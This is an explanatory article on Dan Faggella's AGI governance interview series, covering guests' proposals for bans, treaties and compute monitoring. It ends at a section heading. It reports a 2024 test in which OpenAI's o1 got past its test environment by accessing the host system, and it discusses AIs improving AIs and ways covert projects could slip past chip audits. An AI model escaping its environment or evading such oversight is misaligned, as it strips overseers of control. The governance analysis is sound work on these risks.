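# Dan Faggella's AGI Governance Interviews on The Trajectory

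## The series, its host and the questions it asks

"AGI Governance" is a series of podcast interviews about how much the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be governed, by whom and for what purpose. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Dan Faggella, founder of the market research firm Emerj, hosts the series on his podcast, The Trajectory. He published eleven interviews between November 2024 and late 2025. The guests included a policy strategist at Google DeepMind, a former research chief of Microsoft, a United Nations official, a Chinese scholar of public policy, and several campaigners who want companies to stop short of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human or human institution.

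Companies and governments expect AGI to bring great economic and military power, and many people fear an arms race in which each side speeds up because it expects its rival to do so. Proposed remedies range from technical standards to treaties that would ban some kinds of AI. Governments could enforce such limits through compute monitoring, which tracks the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI. Faggella wants strong international governance but, unusually in this debate, does not want it to keep humans in charge for good. He thinks that advanced AI should eventually produce a successor fit to take over from humanity. Several of his guests reject that aim, so in much of the series, people discuss how to govern AI while disagreeing about what governance should ultimately achieve.

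### Faggella and The Trajectory

Faggella is chief executive and head of research at Emerj, which publishes research on AI for business leaders. The United Nations and INTERPOL have invited him to speak on the near-term dangers of AI, such as deepfakes, cyberattacks and military uses, but his own interest is in the longer term. He writes in *The International Governance of AI*, an essay on Emerj's website, that he has been urging people since 2013 to discuss what humanity should turn itself into, and that this theme led him to found the company.

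In *Introducing 'The Trajectory'*, Faggella announced a video channel, podcast and newsletter on the "realpolitik" of AGI, meant to address two faults he saw in how people talked about AI. The first was their focus on near-term policy, such as whether to speed up or slow down and how to make AI safe, which he considered minor next to the question of what AI is for. The second was moralizing, which he thought stalled progress. Start-up founders called any attempt at regulation anti-capitalist, and policymakers replied that the founders cared only about profit. He still thought moral questions mattered, but he objected to the holier-than-thou manner. In his interviews, he planned to ask guests what purpose they thought people should build AI for, and to treat the incentives of companies and states as facts to work with.

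His ranking of the questions is itself a contestable position. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everybody would not consider safety a minor disagreement, because people have to survive to choose between ends.

### The worthy successor

Faggella uses the term "worthy successor" for a posthuman intelligence so capable and valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He has defined it in writing as a being that surpasses all of humanity in capability, intelligence, "ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value". The journalist Shaun Sutner quotes this definition in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*.

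With the word "subsequently", Faggella treats moral value as a consequence of the other qualities, not as a separate test. In his essay, he argues that humans have moral worth because of their rich consciousness and their ability to understand and create, so a being with vastly more of both would have more worth than humans. He values survival because he wants somebody to keep what he calls the torch of life alive, and he imagines a posthuman intelligence that populates galaxies and reaches parts of space that humans do not understand. The short definition leaves out consciousness, so a reader who saw only that sentence could think he meant that power alone confers moral worth. When the writer Robert Wright interviewed him for *AI After Us* (2026), one topic was whether it matters if an AI is sentient.

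Wright also discussed the label "successionist" with Faggella. Successionism is the view that AI may or should replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. Faggella makes both claims, though someone could accept the forecast and grieve over it. On the podcast that Sutner co-hosts, he predicted that humanity would probably fade out not long after AGI arrived and that people would have little control over the process. He hoped they might at least try to arrange "a nice way of bowing out".

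Faggella sorts other people's views using a three-by-three grid called the Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix. Wood and Chace explain in *The Political Singularity and a Worthy Successor*, an episode of their London Futurists podcast, that one side of the grid stands for the future a person wants as AI grows more powerful, and the other for how they would get there. John Koetsier's *After AGI with Dan Faggella* lists the goals as preservation, progression and ascension, which run roughly from keeping humanity as it is to going beyond it. It lists the methods as control, collaboration and openness.

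The grid separates views that are lumped together in the familiar debate between "accelerationists" and "doomers". Two people may both want a strict international regime for AI, one to keep humans in charge and the other to make the handover go well, and they might support the same rules for some years. Faggella's own essay belongs in the cell for ascension and collaboration. He expects the goals to eventually become a matter of mass politics, at a moment he calls the political singularity, when the public realises that the most important question is whether humanity should create an AI with godlike powers, and on what conditions.

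### "We Unite or We Fight"

The essay on Emerj's website, whose full title adds the words "We Unite or We Fight", is the closest thing the series has to a founding document, and the notes to early episodes link to it. The essay is undated, but its contents suggest that Faggella wrote it around 2020, well before ChatGPT and before the podcast. He treats Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in July 2019 as the start of the race to build superintelligence, and he does not mention the far larger deal between the two companies in January 2023. He also writes of the power struggles of "the next forty years" and gives 2060 as the outer limit of his forecasts.

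The forecast was that super-powerful AI and serious enhancement of the human mind through neural interfaces would both become viable around 2040 to 2060. Sutner later reported Faggella arguing that AGI would arrive sooner than many people think, though with no year given. In June 2025 Faggella opened another run of interviews, "Early Experience of AGI", with an episode whose title is a question about what humans will be good for in five years.

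The rest of Faggella's argument does not depend on the dates. It starts from psychological egoism, the theory that people always act in their own interest. He thinks people are amoral rather than wicked. An arms race is therefore the default condition for any important new technology, because groups seek power that nobody can challenge and cooperate only as long as it benefits them. In an age of AGI, autonomous weapons and engineered diseases, a war over such power could end the human species.

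His argument doesn't need the claim that every human act is selfish, to which philosophers have old and serious objections. An arms race requires only that governments cannot rely on their rivals' restraint, which few people would dispute.

What separates the essay from an ordinary plea for arms control is a further premise, that no species lasts forever. Every species dies out or evolves into something else, so given enough time the most intelligent beings will not be human. Technology, for Faggella, is a faster sort of evolution, which people can perhaps slow and certainly try to guide, but cannot stop. If he is right, keeping humanity permanently as it is drops off the list of options, and governance has only the direction and the manner of the change to work on. (A reader might accept the biology and still wonder about the hurry, since "enough time" could be a million years.)

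From this he derives two tasks for a global governance body. One, which he calls steering, is to keep a "living map" of the futures humanity might move towards, marked as preferable or not, and a plan for reaching the better ones, with the agreement of national leaders and the public. The other is transparency. The body would set standards for the lawful development and use of AI and neurotechnology, revise them as the technology changed, and detect and deter stockpiling, aggression and reckless development. Faggella warns that this would have to be much more complex than nuclear non-proliferation agreements. He says little about how detection would work beyond proposing a "robust global task force".

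Steering has a procedure, which runs backwards from the distant future to the present:

1. Settle the ultimate goals and values, the brilliant but far-away futures worth aiming at.
2. Decide which scenarios are preferable, for humanity or for intelligent life generally, over the next 100 to 200 years.
3. Do the same for the next 20 to 60 years.
4. Work out which policies, norms between states and norms for technology the world would need today in order to reach those first scenarios.
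5. Determine what part individuals, nations and organisations should play in shaping the 20-to-60-year scenarios.

Most proposals for AI governance start near the fourth step, with a specific danger and a rule meant to reduce it. People with very different hopes for the year 2200 can agree to such a rule. Faggella's order makes present policy depend on agreement about distant goals, which would be hard for the United States and China to reach.

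He thinks institutions would not hold without some felt solidarity across borders or, failing that, a shared sense that aggression risks destroying everyone. His suggestions for building solidarity are modest for the size of the problem. They include real-time machine translation, intergovernmental conferences, student exchanges, and freer communication between Americans and Chinese, even though both governments would use it for spying. He would also like more democracies because he thinks they go to war less, though he concedes that this may be his Western bias.

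Faggella is even more frank about the chance that governance will fail. He thinks agreement on the distant goals is "probably impossible", the technology may move faster than any bureaucracy, and inspectors may be unable to see AI because it is "just code". United governance might come only through a war, which might leave nobody to govern. He also concedes that ungoverned competition could produce a more capable AI, better able to survive and spread through the galaxy, which is in tension with the rest of his case. He proposes that we stop hoping for moral consensus or unselfish people and look for an international order that benefits humanity broadly and guards directly against selfish motives. He does not describe that order, and he uses the interviews partly to look for someone who can.

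### The questions and the guests

The notes to the first interview, Faggella's *Sébastien Krier*, and to the third, The Trajectory's *Stephen Ibaraki*, list the same four questions for the series: how important AGI governance is now, on a scale of 1 to 10; what it should try to do; what it might look like in practice; and what innovators and regulators should do now.

The four questions are plainer than a reader of the essay might expect. None mentions a successor, and a guest who has never thought about posthuman minds can answer them all. The second lets guest or host raise the argument about ends. The score out of ten measures only urgency, so a guest who wants a worldwide halt and a guest who wants better technical standards could both say nine.

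Faggella's descriptions of the series changed over time. In the notes to the Krier interview, he calls it an exploration of the posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". The same phrase appears in the notes to Faggella's *Joscha Bach*, an episode of his separate "Worthy Successor" series, so he may have carried it over. In the notes to Faggella's *Andrea Miotti* and *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the subject has become the means, objectives and implementation of governance structures for AGI. The Bach notes also list the podcast's three general questions, which date from its launch: who the powerful players in AGI are and what drives them, what posthuman future we are or should be moving towards, and what we should do about it.

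The table lists the eleven interviews in order. The dates of the third through eighth come from The Trajectory's episode list. The later listing in Faggella's *The Trajectory* confirms the order of the last three.

| No. | Date | Guest | Post at the time | Episode title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2024 | Sébastien Krier | Policy development and strategy, Google DeepMind | Keeping a Pulse on AGI's Takeoff |
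| 2 | November 2024 | Mike Brown | Partner, Shield Capital; former director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit | AI Cooperation and Competition Between the US and China |
| 3 | 13 December 2024 | Stephen Ibaraki | Chairman, REDDS Capital; founder of the UN's AI for Good initiative | The Beginning of AGI Global Coordination |
| 4 | 27 December 2024 | Andrea Miotti | Founder and executive director, ControlAI | A Human-First AI Future |
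| 5 | 10 January 2025 | Connor Leahy | Chief executive, Conjecture | Slamming the Brakes on the AGI Arms Race |
| 6 | 24 January 2025 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Researcher, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway |
| 7 | 12 August 2025 | Toby Ord | Senior researcher, AI Governance Initiative, Oxford University | Crucial Updates on the Evolving AGI Risk Landscape |
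| 8 | 5 September 2025 | Craig Mundie | Adviser on technology and national security; former chief research and strategy officer, Microsoft | Co-Evolution with AI: Industry First, Regulators Later |
| 9 | Late 2025 | Stuart Russell | Professor of computer science, University of California, Berkeley | Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI |
| 10 | Late 2025 | Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua University | A Multi-Pronged Approach to Pre-AGI Coordination |
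| 11 | Late 2025 | Irakli Beridze | Director, Centre for AI and Robotics, UNICRI (the UN's crime and justice research institute) | Can the UN Help with Global AGI Governance? |

A twelfth interview, The Trajectory's *Aza Raskin* (2026), followed on 3 April 2026. Raskin, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, argued that any technology that gives people new power starts a race to exploit it, and that such races tend to end in harm unless people coordinate. Faggella's notes to the interview include neither the four questions nor the three general ones.

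Governance is one of several series on The Trajectory. The longest is "Worthy Successor", which has more than twenty-five episodes. Faggella declared it finished after the sixth, then resumed it in March 2025, during the six months between Yudkowsky's interview and Ord's. He also runs a series on relations between the United States and China over AGI. Some of his conversations about governance are outside the eleven numbered interviews, including one with the physicist Max Tegmark and one with the policy researcher Duncan Cass-Beggs on Emerj's show, The AI in Business Podcast.

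## Guests who want superintelligence stopped or made conditional on safety

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Andrea Miotti, Connor Leahy and Stuart Russell all think companies should not build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. They differ over what would have to change before anyone could try. Yudkowsky's answer is smarter people, Miotti and Leahy's is a mature science of intelligence, and Russell's is evidence that a developer could present to a regulator.

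Faggella's notes to the Miotti and Leahy episodes do not summarise their arguments, but both men explained their positions at length on other podcasts, Miotti in autumn 2024, shortly before his episode appeared, and Leahy in summer 2026. Faggella also interviewed the physicist Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. He published the conversation on The Trajectory in March 2025 as *The Lynchpin Factors to Achieving AGI Governance*. In the notes, he refers listeners to the website Keep the Future Human for Tegmark's framework on AGI.

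### Yudkowsky: one real try

In The Trajectory's *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, Yudkowsky argues that methods for aligning AI, which means giving it goals that fit what people want, have to work the first time they are used on a system able to take over. Engineers can watch a weaker AI fail and correct it, but a failure in one that is able to take over may leave nobody able to correct anything. Success with weaker systems is only indirect evidence that the methods will work on stronger ones.

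People rarely manage hard, unfamiliar projects that way. They tend to be too optimistic at first, and they learn from mistakes they survive. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should make the attempt now. One reckless developer would be enough to cause the disaster, so he wants an international treaty that bans the attempt everywhere and confines AI chips to monitored data centres. Work on narrow AI tools built for particular tasks could continue.

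Yudkowsky's argument depends heavily on how big the jump in ability is between the last AI that could not take over and the first that could. If abilities grow in small steps, developers may get to practice on many systems almost as strong as the dangerous one, and the "first try" will be much like the one before it. This does not refute his argument, because even a small step changes what an AI stands to gain by turning on its developers. But someone who expects developers to learn from that practice will put the danger much lower than he does, and may not think it justifies a worldwide ban.

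Yudkowsky would use the time gained by a ban to enhance human intelligence. He hopes that much more intelligent people could design an AI that shares human aims and doesn't need to be controlled, and that they would be better at noticing when their own plans were based on wishful thinking. Because the plan doesn't rely on control, it avoids the obvious objection that a person with an IQ of 200 could no more control a superintelligence than anyone else could.

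According to the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, enhancing humans won't let them keep pace with AI. The page compares enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to compete with the Model T. Brain implants would have to do better than screens, which already feed information into the brain quite well, and scientists are far from decoding how the brain stores skills and beliefs. Research on that problem might help AI developers first. The page still recommends enhancement, in case smarter people can find a way out of the situation.

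So the ban has to come first and stay in place for a long time. Genetically enhanced children would need about twenty years to grow up, and the technique would have to be made safe before that. Enhancing adults would be quicker, but nobody knows how to do it. Yudkowsky tells Faggella that governance is not his area of expertise, and he says more about what institutions must achieve than about how to design them.

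### Miotti: twenty years without superintelligence

Miotti's nonprofit, ControlAI, has such a design. *A Narrow Path* starts from the assumption that superintelligence threatens human extinction, and sets out what governments would have to do in three phases:

- Phase 0, safety: countries pass laws and set up institutions that keep anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years.
- Phase 1, stability: an international system stops those measures from collapsing under rivalry between states or secret work by rogue groups.
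- Phase 2, flourishing: scientists learn to measure and predict intelligence, and engineers use that knowledge to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

On the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti said the plan's twenty-year figure was partly a way to force precision, because it made it necessary to ask whether all the measures together would really hold off superintelligence for that long. He also thought governments would need most of that time to build the institutions. He still expected AI to transform work and education in the meantime, since the plan leaves most AI alone and treats it as a tool, not a "successor species".

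Phase 0 would prohibit AI with certain dangerous properties. One rule would bar AIs from improving other AIs. It applies to what ControlAI calls found systems, which developers produce through mathematical optimisation instead of writing line by line. Getting considerable help from GPT-4 to develop GPT-5 would break the rule, but using AI to design chips or transcribe a meeting of AI developers would not. Courts would settle the cases in between.

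The plan would also ban AIs that can break out of their environment. Miotti's example was a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. A fault made the test impossible to solve as set, so the model gained access to the system running it, started a new environment and solved the problem there. Although the model never left the server, it got past a boundary. The plan also prohibits "unbounded" AI, meaning any system whose developers cannot say before deployment what the system will be unable to do. The maker of a program that only reads cancer scans can easily say that it will not hack a bank. This is far harder for a general chatbot, although Miotti suggested that a developer might, for instance, show that the training data contained no chemistry.

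The rule against AIs improving AIs matters most, because an AI that can redesign itself could get round the other limits. It is also the hardest to win support for. A reader who commented on the plan's announcement thought the rule would do little against most other dangers and would prove either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. Adopting it would be far more disruptive now than it was then. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly used to build their successors. A ban would therefore disrupt how a leading company ordinarily works, which strengthens both the supporters' case for the rule and the industry's reasons to oppose it.

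Miotti modeled his enforcement proposal on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each country would license its own developers. An international agency would monitor stocks of computing power and check that countries applied the safety conditions, and countries would also inspect one another. The system would prohibit publishing the weights of the most dangerous models. Weights are the numbers that make a model work, and anyone could copy them once they were published.

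Faggella suggested to Miotti that this was authoritarian. Miotti replied that nobody is allowed to build a nuclear weapon in their backyard, and few people mind. He added that the more widely dangerous AI spreads, the more surveillance people will eventually need to stay safe from it. The nuclear comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks all such limits are tyrannical. It is less useful for deciding how far inspectors' powers should extend, because many more businesses need computers than plutonium.

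### Leahy: making the attempt a crime

Leahy ran the safety company Conjecture when Faggella interviewed him, and is now ControlAI's US director. On Modern CTO Podcast's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence*, he proposed that the United States make it a crime to try to build superintelligence, as it is to try to build a nuclear bomb even if the attempt fails. The law would also regulate the steps toward superintelligence, especially AI that builds better AI. He also wants a "trust but verify" agreement under which the United States and China can each check that the other is complying.

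A criminal law needs a definition, but Leahy admits that nobody knows where superintelligence begins. ControlAI takes its definition from a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which called for testing and study, not a ban. It covers, roughly, autonomous software that could threaten the existence of the US government. Leahy defends its breadth by comparing AI developers to people driving towards a cliff in thick fog, who should stop or go so slowly that they could not fall off. He would let them move the limit as understanding improved, and after some generations of research he would be open to superintelligence.

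A vague limit is harder to enforce against AI companies than against drivers in fog. Prosecutors have to show that a defendant crossed a line, and companies will say they were nowhere near it. The rules on AI that builds AI would probably be more effective, because inspectors can look for a practice more easily than for a future level of ability.

Leahy thinks people can end the race because most of the politicians who could end it have not heard of the problem. He estimates that over 90% of the people he meets in and around Congress know nothing of superintelligence, and that more than 80% leave a half-hour meeting alarmed, Republicans and Democrats alike. A former member told him that the handbook for new members allowed 25 minutes a week for reading and learning. He also does not think campaigners can wait for a disaster to change minds. He says civil rights activists spent decades preparing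 for the moments that moved the public, and that a shock without such preparation achieves little.

These are an advocate's impressions of his own meetings, and a politician risks much less by expressing alarm than by voting to halt a rich industry. Still, campaigners can test his explanation, because it implies that support should grow as more lawmakers hear the case. It accounts for less of the difficulty with China. Persuading Congress could stop American companies, but an agreement with Beijing would also need inspectors able to catch either side cheating.

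### Russell: no proof, no permission

Russell describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma in The Trajectory's *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI*. Each company gains by racing, whatever its rivals do, though all might prefer that nobody raced. He therefore wants governments to set and enforce red lines. Faggella reissued the interview for business listeners as The AI in Business Podcast's *Human Compatible AI and AGI Risks* (2025). A machine-made summary of that episode lists four things an AI must not do: copy itself, break into other systems, impersonate people, or improve its own capabilities without human oversight.

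Developers would have to show that a system will not cross these lines before they proceed. The regulator would set the safety standard and let engineers decide how to meet it, as with nuclear power stations and aircraft. Russell does not seem to want mathematical certainty in every case. At a summit in India, he recommended setting an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. A small chance that a chatbot passes for human might be tolerable, but the same chance of losing control of it would not be.

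Companies object that a government cannot demand safety that nobody knows how to achieve. Russell calls this a fallacy and says that developers who do not know how to avoid killing people need to stop. He imagines an airline industry that breeds larger and larger birds to carry passengers. The birds keep eating the passengers, and the breeders eventually realise that they have chosen a technology that can never be safe.

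For the most powerful systems, his condition would therefore be a ban in practice. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted a lab employee who admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and a lab cannot prove that a plan works before it has one. By contrast, a rule requiring an AI to disclose what it is would stop hardly anything.

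Russell's ban has no fixed term, and a developer could end it by producing the required evidence. His own laboratory works on "assistance games", in which an AI watches what a person does, infers the person's goal and helps with it, so far in the video game Minecraft. A regulator could approve such a system while refusing today's designs. Under commercial pressure, it could also accept a few reassuring tests as proof and let development go ahead. The ban's effect therefore depends on the standard of evidence, which Russell wants governments to set.

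He would begin international cooperation with principles that every country can accept, such as disclosure, and leave the harder questions for later. This may build habits of cooperation, but it does little at first about the prisoner's dilemma, since countries agree most easily to the rules that restrict them least. One company founder told him that the best case was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because only that would make governments take the problem seriously.

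### Can compute monitoring enforce a limit?

Faggella worried in his essay that inspectors could not see AI because it is "just code". The usual answer is to monitor compute. Miotti pointed out that advanced AI needs big, expensive machines in large data centres, and that very few companies can make the chips. Yudkowsky's treaty depends on knowing where the chips are, and Leahy's agreement with China would need something similar. Even Russell's regulator can only judge the developers it knows about.

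The simplest rule would be a fixed limit on the number of operations used to train a model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) has made such a limit look much weaker. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A treaty banning training runs above 10^26 operations would have permitted all of them.

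The problem also grows with time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of g each year, a model that takes C operations to train today will take C/g^t after t years. To hold ability constant, the treaty would have to lower its limit at the same rate. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in training, so a run of 10^26 operations needs about 29,000 H100s for a hundred days. The table shows how many H100s would match that run in the same hundred days in later years, for two illustrative rates of progress.

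| Years from now | Efficiency doubles every two years | Efficiency triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 chips | 29,000 chips |
| 5 | 5,100 | 120 |
| 10 | 910 | Less than one |
| 20 | 28 | Less than one |

Efficiency is unlikely to triple every year for a decade, especially if governments have banned much of the research. But even the rate in the slow column is a problem for a plan meant to last twenty years, because by the end a project could do in an ordinary office what now takes a large data centre. Lowering the limit in advance would cover many harmless projects and give inspectors far more sites to watch. A training limit also doesn't count the computing a model uses when it answers, which Toby Ord discusses in his interview.

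In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Kaplan's disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user added that covert projects must be easier than treaty planners had assumed, so no pause could last as long. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan had said "most" models, and that the strongest might well have needed more. He guessed that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that new methods get about three times as much from the same amount of computing. On those figures, a rival would still need 10^26 operations to match it, which would require a large installation that is hard to hide, at least for now.

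A better reply is that a treaty could monitor the whole stock of chips instead of setting a training threshold. *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a scheme in which American and Chinese auditors inspect each other's data centres and track new chips from the factory. Each country could then be confident that at least 98.5% of the other's chips were in sites it could audit. Inspectors would check what the machines were doing, so a small but dangerous run in a monitored site would be as illegal as a large one. Yudkowsky's proposal is similar, and so is Miotti's, since he warned in 2024 that compute was only a proxy for ability and that policy must not rest on thresholds alone.

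A country with the equivalent of two million H100s could hide the remaining 1.5%, or 30,000 chips, which is just enough for a run of 10^26 operations in about a hundred days. Auditing chips would catch a big secret programme and slow a small one, but it could not enforce a ban for decades while researchers kept publishing better training methods. To last that long, a ban would probably have to cap the world's stock of chips or restrict research on more efficient training. Governments would find it much harder to police research than data centres, and many scientists who accept inspections of machines would object to limits on publication.

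AI companies have begun to propose other measures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects better methods as well as more computing. But Kaplan notes that it leaves out the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, and he sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Outsiders also cannot measure loss without access to the model. A limit based on it may help companies that want to keep a promise, but is of little use if a government intends to cheat.

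### How far a ban has come

By December 2026 no ban had become law in the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that September. According to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for AI. ControlAI was still drafting its own bill when Leahy spoke in the summer. In Britain, ControlAI counts over 100 lawmakers as supporters of its campaign, though this does not commit them to a particular law.

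Many people in the industry now call for "pacing", which is a weaker demand. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes a comparison in which a pause means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine to the car. The two camps are closest to agreeing on AI that improves itself. Casar has named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress, and Kaplan writes that developers must avoid it "without human oversight". Russell attaches the same condition to his red line.

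## Guests who want coordination while development continues

The other seven guests emphasize getting companies and governments to coordinate as AI improves more than stopping it, though one of them, Toby Ord, has since moved towards a moratorium. They differ over who should lead. Craig Mundie would begin with industry, Mike Brown focuses on the two rival governments, Irakli Beridze and Stephen Ibaraki work through the United Nations, and Xue Lan wants all of these at once. Sébastien Krier talks more about markets and adaptation than about which institution should lead. Faggella's notes to the Krier, Brown and Ibaraki episodes give the guests' jobs but not their arguments, so what these three have said and done elsewhere is the best guide to their views.

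### Krier: watching what AI can do

The title of Krier's interview on The Trajectory, *Keeping a Pulse on AGI's Takeoff*, suggests an approach in which policymakers track AI's abilities and adjust as they change. On Justified Posteriors' *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, Krier, speaking for himself and not Google DeepMind, rejected definitions of AGI based on its economic effects, because a ban that prevented those effects would then mean AGI didn't exist. He prefers his colleague Shane Legg's definition, based on the range of mental tasks a system can do. By that standard he thought AGI had not arrived, because the systems he used didn't learn on the job as a new employee does and recombined ideas more than they invented them.

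This kind of definition is useful to regulators because they can test for abilities, but they also have to decide what to test. Krier expects much of AI's value to come from scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools, private data and permissions. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that knowledge of local circumstances is scattered among many people and that no central planner can collect it. Krier doubts that one giant model could guess what every business needs, and expects a division of labour instead. If he is right, testing the model alone will understate what a company can do with it.

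He also hopes for "Coasean bargaining". Ronald Coase argued that when negotiating costs little, people can settle many conflicts by paying one another, as a noisy factory might pay its neighbours, without a regulator choosing the outcome. AI agents could lower the cost of negotiating enough to do this on a large scale. This would suit disputes in which the parties can find each other and pay for the damage, but it would be much less useful against a catastrophe, since no developer could compensate everybody.

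Adapting as you go also assumes that dangers will appear early enough for someone to respond. Krier said alignment had gone better than he expected in 2017, so he can accept this assumption more easily than Yudkowsky, who thinks good results with weaker systems are weak evidence about the more powerful system he worries about.

### Ord: what a rule should measure

Developers can also increase a model's ability after training has set its weights by running it for longer on each task. Running a trained model is called inference. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), Ord argued that a shift of computing from training to inference would change who benefits from powerful AI and undermine rules based on training. He discussed the subject with 80,000 Hours that May. His Trajectory interview with Faggella, *Crucial Updates on the Evolving AGI Risk Landscape*, covers deployment,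 the limits of current training methods, and learning by imitation.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion weights on 8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) ≈ 9.6 × 10^24 operations.

This is just below 10^25, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight, or 4 × 10^11 in total. An H100 chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second could therefore produce roughly 1,000 tokens a second across all its users, though real chips usually produce fewer. The table compares a short answer with a long effort, in which the model makes 100 attempts of 100,000 tokens each and picks the best.

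| | Short answer | Long effort |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | 9.6 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Tokens per task | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Time on one H100 | 1 second | 2.8 hours |
| Chips needed for a million tasks a day | 12 | 116,000 |
| Tasks a day on 100 chips | 8.6 million | 864 |

If a model is only dangerous or valuable when it uses a lot of computation on each task, a thief with the weights and 100 chips gains fairly little compared with a company that has a huge data centre. Ord therefore thought that inference scaling would make it less important whether weights were published or stolen, and that the first human-level systems might be too expensive to run in large numbers.

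A training limit would treat both columns the same, and here it would catch neither. At a million long efforts a day, the company would use more computing on inference in two and a half days than it had used on training. A rule requiring data centres to report their largest customers would catch this, but it would miss someone who rented a single chip for an afternoon and needed only one long effort to design a weapon. For that case, regulators would have to test models with as much inference as a determined user could afford, and require safeguards that still worked at that level.

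Ord's essay also describes a second use of inference, inside the lab. A developer can have the model make long efforts, train it to produce the best results quickly, and repeat the process with the improved model. Someone who monitored only released products would learn of this late. In the example, a million long efforts would take 4 × 10^24 operations, bringing the total to 1.36 × 10^25. That would put the model over the European threshold, but only if the rule counted operations spent on making training data. If the method worked perfectly, twelve chips could then do what had needed 116,000, and stolen weights would be very valuable again. Ord considered the effects of this second use more ambiguous, and thought it could become a form of recursive self-improvement.

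Ord gives governance two targets that a training threshold misses: large-scale deployment and labs' use of their own models. In June 2025, two months before Faggella published their interview, Ord also discussed what past scientific moratoria could teach us about AGI on Forethought's *Inference scaling, AI agents, and moratoria*. By July 2026, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he preferred a moratorium to a pause and was listing ways for the United States and China to verify a deal, which puts him closer to Russell and Miotti than to Krier.

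### Mundie: companies first

Mundie thinks rules could develop from the bottom up. In The Trajectory's *Co-Evolution with AI*, he and Faggella discuss how commercial pressure and cooperation between companies in different countries might produce them. For instance, a bank that buys AI from both California and Shenzhen would want both suppliers to meet the same standard, which would give the suppliers a reason to agree on one before any regulator asked.

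*Craig Mundie and Tom Friedman on global AI governance*, a post to an internet researchers' mailing list, quotes him describing a "wrapper" around an existing AI that checks each request and proposed output against a set of rules and digitally signs the outputs it permits. The rules would come from something like a giant curated wiki to which each country contributed its own.

The phrase "Industry first" in the episode's title describes only part of Mundie's plan, because companies might build the wrapper but countries would decide what it allowed. In Marketplace's *Reimagining the long-term alignment of human and AI advancements* (2025), he wanted industry and government leaders to reach a treaty-like agreement on the use of AI.

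Mundie would have AI do much of the huge job of reconciling the laws and customs of nearly 200 countries. He told the podcast 3 Takeaways that AI handles such complex problems better than any tool people have built, and that people should think of it as a new species with which they will co-evolve. But people would then be trusting an AI to help interpret the rules for AI, so they would need an independent way to find its mistakes.

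The signature also matters only where somebody refuses unsigned outputs. Banks and hospitals might refuse them, but an army or a laboratory using its own model to build the next one would not need to, and the race is most intense among armies and laboratories. Mundie's scheme looks promising for trade in AI services but weak as a restraint on the leading developers.

Competition law makes joint restraint even harder, because an agreement among rivals to produce less or later is a classic antitrust problem. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for slowing development by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government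 for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

The subscribers have a difficult case if speeches are their only evidence. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour is not enough to plead a conspiracy without facts suggesting an agreement. But if the companies did agree, good motives might not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Court refused to accept public safety as a defence for engineers who had banned competitive bidding. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. So companies can set technical standards on their own, but they would be unwise to arrange a slowdown before the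 government is involved.

### Xue, Beridze and Ibaraki: what the UN can add

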